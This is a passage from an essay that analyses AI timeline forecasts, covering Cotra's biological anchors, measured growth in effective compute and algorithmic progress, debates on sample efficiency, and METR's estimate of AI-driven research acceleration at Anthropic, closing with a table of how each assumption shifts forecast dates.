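The genome anchor uses the same formula with only 750 million parameters, so it needs far fewer data points. Cotra doubts it for two reasons. First, a mouse's genome is about as large as ours, so the anchor implies that a mouse-sized model that could learn a new video game in about an hour should have cost roughly $2.25 million to train in 2020, and nobody had made one. Second, nobody knew how to design a network in which so few parameters control so much computation. This second reason could also explain why no such mouse-sized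 model existed, which makes its absence weaker evidence against the anchor than it seems.

### How the lifetime figure grows from 10^24 to 10^28

The lifetime anchor starts with a simple multiplication:

10^15 FLOP a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra then multiplies the result by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", for four reasons. One is that models already train on far more than a lifetime of experience. She counts 100 lifetimes for GPT-3, 200 for OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, and 10,000 for AlphaStar. Another is that she expects a model that needs ten times as much computation per second as a brain to need more data too, because it will probably have more parameters. Training it would then take about a hundred times as much computation.

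Another reason comes from comparing technology with nature. In an informal survey that Cotra cites, human inventions took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thinks training a model is more like manufacturing than running. Finally, babies may be born with priors about faces, objects or language, and researchers would have to use computation to build these in or let a model learn them.

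Including both the first and last reasons may count the same thing twice. If models need many lifetimes of data because they lack a baby's priors, the extra lifetimes already account for the missing priors. The number of lifetimes also depends on how Cotra counts. Her figure of 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 assumes a person who reads about three tokens a second, day and night, for 32 years. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would be 1,500 lifetimes if she used Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a childhood.

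The increase from 10^27 to 10^28 has a different source. Cotra reasons that if an affordable amount of computation had been enough in 2020, some company would already have trained a transformative model. She therefore rules out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and reduces the probability of values up to 10^27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises the median of the rest. Altogether, four of the anchor's 28 orders of magnitude come from adjustments that were not based on any measurement of what innate priors are worth.

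### Turning orders of magnitude into years

To turn computation into dates, forecasters use effective compute, which is the amount of computation a developer can afford multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If it grows by the same factor every year, then

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth factor).

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Cotra, and later Tom Davidson, who extended her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI measured actual growth of 10.7-fold. An order of magnitude therefore takes 1.8 years at the expected rate and just under one year at the measured rate. The 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors take about 23 years at the expected rate and about 13 at the measured one.

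The table below starts from GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and assumes steady growth.

| Anchor | Median reached at 3.6-fold growth | Median reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2038 |

These dates are not Cotra's forecast, because she did not assume steady growth. According to Epoch AI, she expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, those later rates give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, so 13 orders of magnitude would take 33 years. Her model put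 the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

At the measured rate of algorithmic progress, the largest training runs of late 2026 would be equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP using 2020 methods. That is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median, yet AI has not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, but it is not decisive because the anchor's range extends well above its median.

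### The largest error was in algorithmic progress

Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI measured a threefold improvement each year. By Astral Codex Ten's figures, this error explains about three quarters of the shortfall in her forecast of yearly growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which she had left out. She predicted spending and the price of computation fairly well.

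Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied chiefly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise a task that nobody has achieved. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

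Alexander concludes that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, since the highest and lowest cancel out. Added up from the anchor that needs the least compute, the weights reach 5%, 25%, 35% and then 65% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the halfway point falls within that anchor. It would still fall there if evolution's entire 10% were moved to the lifetime anchor. By contrast, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date for the medium-horizon median forward by about eight years. When others reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

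The anchors matter much more to anyone who relies on just one of them. They also matter for the extremes of the forecast, such as the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years or that it doesn't arrive this century. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's upper bound, not Cotra's estimate. The mistake adds four to seven years to that anchor's date but has almost no effect on the median of the whole forecast.

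Holden Karnofsky's use of the framework depends less on its details. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he uses it to judge when a lack of computation would stop being a good reason to doubt that transformative AI will arrive. He accepts that it leaves out possible breakthroughs and obstacles such as finding suitable training data. He gave transformative AI a probability of at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. Faster growth makes computation plentiful sooner, but it does not remove the other obstacles.

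#### How much algorithmic progress is really better data

The measured gain in efficiency, the number that most affected the forecast, may partly reflect better training data. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, calls it quite plausible that much of the gain came from better data. A developer who replaces careless web text with worked solutions needs less computation to reach the same skill, even if the learning algorithm is no better.

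Patel makes a similar argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks competitors can catch up this quickly because querying a rival's model lets them copy its data but not its training methods. This evidence is indirect, because methods also spread when researchers publish them or change companies.

If better data explains much of the progress, the 10.7-fold growth may not last. Forethought points out that developers have so far improved their data mainly by collecting what skilled people already know. Once models need better data than the best experts can provide, somebody will have to create it from scratch. Extending the 10.7-fold growth for another decade assumes that creating this data will be about as easy as collecting it has been.

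### Whether automation needs human efficiency

Patel accepts a nearly millionfold gap between human and machine learning efficiency, but his forecast for office work barely depends on it, because a company trains a model once and then uses it everywhere. Suppose expert examples for one office skill cost $10 million. Over a billion uses, that is one cent per use, and even a model that needed 100 times as much data would cost a dollar per use. But if the skill comes up only a thousand times before it changes, the original $10 million comes to $10,000 per use.

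His argument therefore depends on how much of a job consists of common tasks that developers can prepare a model for in advance. He thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly require more than that, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Knoche similarly concludes that even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, people would keep an advantage only in work that both changes faster than developers can retrain a model and costs more to automate than to pay people to do.

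Yarrow Bouchard, by contrast, treats efficiency as part of what AGI means. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists six unsolved problems: data efficiency, hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard argues that large language models have made no progress on any of them, and that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. Bouchard thinks nobody can sensibly guess a date beyond that, because we cannot predict when basic research will succeed.

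This argument is strongest if all six problems must be solved and none is close to a solution. One premise is true by definition, because *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, also by Bouchard, requires AGI to learn from as little data as people do. Under that definition, a system could do most office work and still not be AGI, so Bouchard and Patel could agree about the economy while giving very different dates for AGI.

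Bouchard also claims that if AI that learns inefficiently cannot handle driving, which is routine, it should be even less able to automate complex work such as science. By late 2026, however, AI had proved major open theorems in mathematics and theoretical computer science without first learning as efficiently as people do. Robots still could not do complex, open-ended physical work.

How hard a task is for people therefore seems to be a worse guide to AI progress than how easily a computer can generate practice and mark the results. A program can check millions of proofs a day, while a robot that drops a plate has to clean up before it tries again. Patel's argument also needs some revision, because proving a theorem no one has proved before is not a common task. In fields with reliable checking, models have gone well beyond the work that developers could show them in advance.

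### Whether closing the gap saves computation

Byrnes thinks AI is missing an algorithm, and that finding it would sharply reduce the computation needed. He writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that human-level AI running at human speed would need something like "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training. If a GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI, performs 10^14 FLOP a second, a billion seconds of training takes 10^23 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below Cotra's lifetime median.

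Cotra had ruled out figures that low because companies could already afford that much compute. But her argument applies to methods that researchers knew in 2020, and Byrnes means one they have not discovered. Since the hardware already exists, his timeline depends on when somebody finds the algorithm, not on how fast available compute grows.

This view rests on two premises: that the brain's useful computation is modest, which he bases on neuroscience, and that a human-like learner works differently from a very large language model. In a discussion of Knoche's essay, Byrnes argues for the second premise on the grounds that people keep learning throughout life, plan using a model of the world, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like the layers of a language model.

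Knoche agrees that language models lack planning with a world model, but expects that adding it would require more computation. He thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, small models and missing priors, and that the remedies for the rest mostly involve extra processing of each piece of data. He estimates that training AGI would take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best consumer GPU could supply. He also doubts that the brain has a better way of adjusting its connections than AI training does, because any rule the brain uses must work with slow, noisy cells that communicate only locally.

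The experiments so far mostly support Knoche. Kim and colleagues reduced the data they needed by training several larger models on the same data many times, and EfficientZero V2 learns more from two hours of play by simulating many more. But training on patterns from simple grid rules saved both data and computation, so saving one does not always require more of the other. All these experiments use known methods, so they show how much computation it takes to close part of the gap today but cannot rule out the algorithm that Byrnes expects.

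The two views give very different dates in Cotra's formula. Suppose a new method needed 100,000 times less data. If the work on each data point stayed the same, the required computation would fall by the same factor, and the date would come five to nine years earlier. But the date would not move if each data point took 100,000 times as much work. To tell which to expect, a forecaster needs to know how much computation closing the data gap would take, as well as how large the gap is.

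### Whether inefficient AI can find an efficient algorithm

AI companies may be able to automate research before they solve sample efficiency, and then have AI solve it. Forethought argues that this would work because, once AI can match human AI researchers, many copies working quickly could make years of progress in one year, and because human learning shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible.

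Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new domains, even though trained networks transfer poorly, in response to the objection that an algorithm developed on computer tasks might fail in the outside world. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people also use it to study string theory.

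Forethought then estimates how long AI would take to learn ordinary jobs. If a thousand people in one job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. If a person takes three years to master the job, that is plenty for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person. An AI that needed 100 times as much experience would have just enough, while one that needed 10,000 times as much would need recordings from 100,000 people. The plan therefore requires AI to find a much better algorithm first, or to depend much less on new data than current systems do.

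Forethought accepts that poor sample efficiency would slow the process. Today's models can use the transformer well because people have written millions of articles and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it, so a model that learns slowly may be worse at using the replacement than at using older methods. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the research phase, but it thinks they might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

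In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that efficiency does not help when there is no data at all. Most writing about work describes it without recording how anyone did it. A model can read a lot of advice about negotiation without seeing one complete negotiation and its results. Some data, such as how customers respond to a new product, will not exist until AI acts in the world. Reed also doubts that AI in a data centre could tell whether its new algorithm was any good. He says, for example, that project maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept.

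Human learning supports both sides. It transfers to tasks that evolution never selected for, as Forethought says. But evolution also tested every version of it in the physical world over hundreds of millions of years, which fits Reed's view that an efficient learner has to be proven on real problems. Neither side gives a firm date. Reed expects progress to depend on companies deploying AI and collecting what it learns, while Forethought thinks AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the research phase ending.

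#### Evidence from Anthropic

The first step of this plan has begun. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Its team spent 11 weeks studying internal results, computing and staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, which growth in computation did not explain, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

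The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the tests. The figure was 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central figure.

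Even so, the result weakens any argument that AI must learn as efficiently as people before it can speed up AI research. But it does not show that AI can invent an efficient learner, because better performance on well-defined tasks could come from more data, more practice or many small improvements.

Cotra now expects events to move much faster than she forecast in her 2020 model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls this the naive extrapolation, and it needs no biological anchor. If effective compute grew twice as fast, covering the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would take about six years instead of about 13. Further acceleration would make the choice of anchor matter even less.

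### How much each choice changes a forecast

The table converts each order of magnitude into 1 to 1.8 years, the range between measured and expected growth. Unless otherwise noted, each effect applies to a forecast that uses only the relevant anchor. Ranges without units are in orders of magnitude.

| Choice | Plausible range | Forecasts it enters | Direction and size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
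| Computation evolution used, after corrections for luck and for engineers' advantages | 16, from 10^31 to 10^47 FLOP | Cotra's evolution anchor | A higher figure means a later date, by up to 16 to 29 years, but the anchor has only a tenth of the weight |
| One lifetime or all of evolution as the anchor | 13 | Cotra and Davidson | Choosing evolution adds 13 to 23 years |
| The brain's computation per second | 10, from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP | Cotra's lifetime and neural network anchors, and Byrnes | A higher figure adds up to 10 to 18 years to the lifetime anchor, and about twice as much to the neural network anchors |
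| How long a model waits for feedback | 7 between the short and long medians | Cotra's neural network anchors | A longer wait adds 7 to 13 years |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold | Every forecast based on computation | Faster growth brings the medium-horizon date forward by about 9 years |
| Pretraining compared with childhood or with evolution | About 5 | Patel, Bouchard and, to a lesser extent, Byrnes | Comparing it with evolution removes most of the data gap, but sets no date by itself |
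| The cost of closing a data gap of 100,000 | 0 to 5 | Byrnes, Knoche and Cotra's neural network anchors | The date comes 5 to 9 years earlier if the work per data point stays the same, and does not move if that work rises as fast as the data falls |
| Adjustments to the raw lifetime figure | 4, from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP | Cotra's lifetime anchor | Including them adds 4 to 7 years |
| Visual data a child uses | 6, from 10 to 10 million bits a second | Knoche's comparison of people with models | The highest figure reverses the data gap, but Cotra's dates do not change |
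| Information in the genome | 2, from 7.5 to 775 megabytes | Cotra's genome anchor and Patel's reply about evolution | The smallest figure brings the genome anchor forward by 2 to 3 years and strengthens Patel's reply |
| Words a child hears by 18 | 1, from 22 million to 216 million | Every argument from the data gap | Fewer words widen the gap up to tenfold, which changes none of the conclusions above |
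| Making models as large as possible | About 1 | Patel and Knoche | Cuts the data needed up to about tenfold, but raises the computation |
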